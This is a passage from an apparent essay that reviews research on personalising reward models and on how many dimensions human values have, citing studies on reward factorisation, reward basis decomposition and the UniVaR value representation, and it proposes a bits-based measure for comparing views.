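In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) assumed that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, and trained a neural network to find those functions from many users' choices. They could then estimate a new person's weights from 10 to 20 well-chosen questions. In a test with real users, people preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, although this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from personalisation.

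This is a practical version of the bottleneck argument, and it has the same limitation. A few answers from a new user are enough only because the network has already learned the shared functions. Shenfeld and colleagues note that training an ordinary reward model, which predicts which responses people will prefer, often takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

A more recent study found no benefit from giving people their own directions. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's preferences into a direction that everyone shares and a personal adjustment. They tested this on two datasets of choices between chatbot answers: PRISM, with 1,029 people, and Community Alignment, from which they took 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each.

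The shared direction correctly predicted 63% of new choices in PRISM and about 67% in Community Alignment, where guessing would give 50%. In Community Alignment, removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The adjustments didn't improve predictions even for people with at least 250 comparisons. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* predicts that, if values have about ten dimensions, extra comparisons should start to help less after about 150. These data can't test that prediction for individuals, because personal comparisons didn't help.

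The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. When Eldagla and colleagues added artificial preferences to the PRISM data, giving two groups opposite ones, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that the method could have missed weaker preferences, or ones the model represents differently. Shenfeld and colleagues report large gains on PRISM, perhaps because they trained a network to find the shared functions, while Eldagla's team looked for directions in a fixed model's activations.

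A single direction did as well as many, but it isn't easy to describe. Eldagla and colleagues compared the shared direction with directions for 11 named concepts, including confidence, fluency and helpfulness. The cosine similarities were about 0.03 to 0.08, so each concept accounts for less than 1% of the shared direction's squared length. The concept directions were also unreliable. When two language models each wrote example texts for "repetition", the two sets of texts gave somewhat opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.25.

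The direction also depends on the underlying model, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already trained on other people's preferences. The model's original direction for scoring answers was almost at a right angle to the new one, with a similarity of 0.05 in Community Alignment, but the scores from the two directions had a correlation of .75. Directions that look unrelated can therefore represent much the same preferences, because the model's activations already contain most of the relevant information.

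Eldagla's team also found that a formatting error can produce a single dimension. The published code for LoRe, an earlier method for personalising reward models, had stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. LoRe's preference directions were meant to differ, but they all converged on the one that detected this formatting, and accuracy was about 98%. With the error fixed, the directions no longer converged and accuracy fell to about 59%.

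### A high-dimensional map of values

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* that surveys with 6, 10 or 19 dimensions are likely to miss much of what matters. They collected 87 values from existing theories and surveys and had language models write questions about each. They put the questions to 15 models in up to 25 languages and translated the answers into English. They then trained a network called UniVaR on about a million questions and answers from eight of the models to turn each answer into a long list of numbers.

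UniVaR is trained on the assumption that each combination of model and language has its own values. It learns to give answers similar lists of numbers if they come from the same combination, and different lists if they don't. On new questions, it identified the right combination out of 127 about 20% of the time, compared with 0.8% for guessing and 4% for the best ordinary text representation. On questions unrelated to values, such as programming tasks, its accuracy fell to about 2.6%.

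The fall suggests that UniVaR detects more than a model's general writing style. But it trained only on questions about values, so it may have learned habits of style that appear only in answers to such questions. It would also learn to separate two models with the same values if they phrased their answers differently.

The length of UniVaR's lists of numbers is a design choice, so it doesn't show that values have many dimensions. Cahyawijaya and colleagues didn't test how many of the numbers UniVaR needs. When they drew the results on a two-dimensional map, answers in the same language clustered together, and languages from related cultures were often close to each other. Two dimensions were enough to show some broad cultural patterns, though not necessarily the finer differences the team wanted to capture.

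### What each side would have to show

Someone who thinks values are simple would have to show that a few components predict people's judgements of new actions almost as well as the same people's earlier answers do. They would also have to show that each component has a short description. Finding a direction in a model doesn't show this, because the model was trained on a huge amount of human writing about right and wrong.

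Someone who thinks values are complicated can't cite the model's size as evidence, because most of the model does other things. They would have to show that predictions of people's judgements keep improving as the description of values gets longer, well beyond what a short list of principles can achieve. Their case would also be stronger if the weights that place actions along the goodness direction made up a substantial share of the model.

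Both sides could use the same measure. A learner predicts people's judgements one at a time and sees the right answer after each prediction. If it gave the right answer a probability of p, that judgement costs

log₂(1/p)

bits. A guess between two options costs 1 bit, and a correct prediction made with 90% confidence costs 0.15. The total shows how much information the learner still needed from people. If a learner that understood language but had read nothing about right and wrong soon began to predict well, the total would stay low and values would be simple in the sense that matters for teaching them. If only a learner that had read about morality did well, most of the information would have come from its reading. The hard part would be building the first learner, because moral judgements run through so much of what people write.
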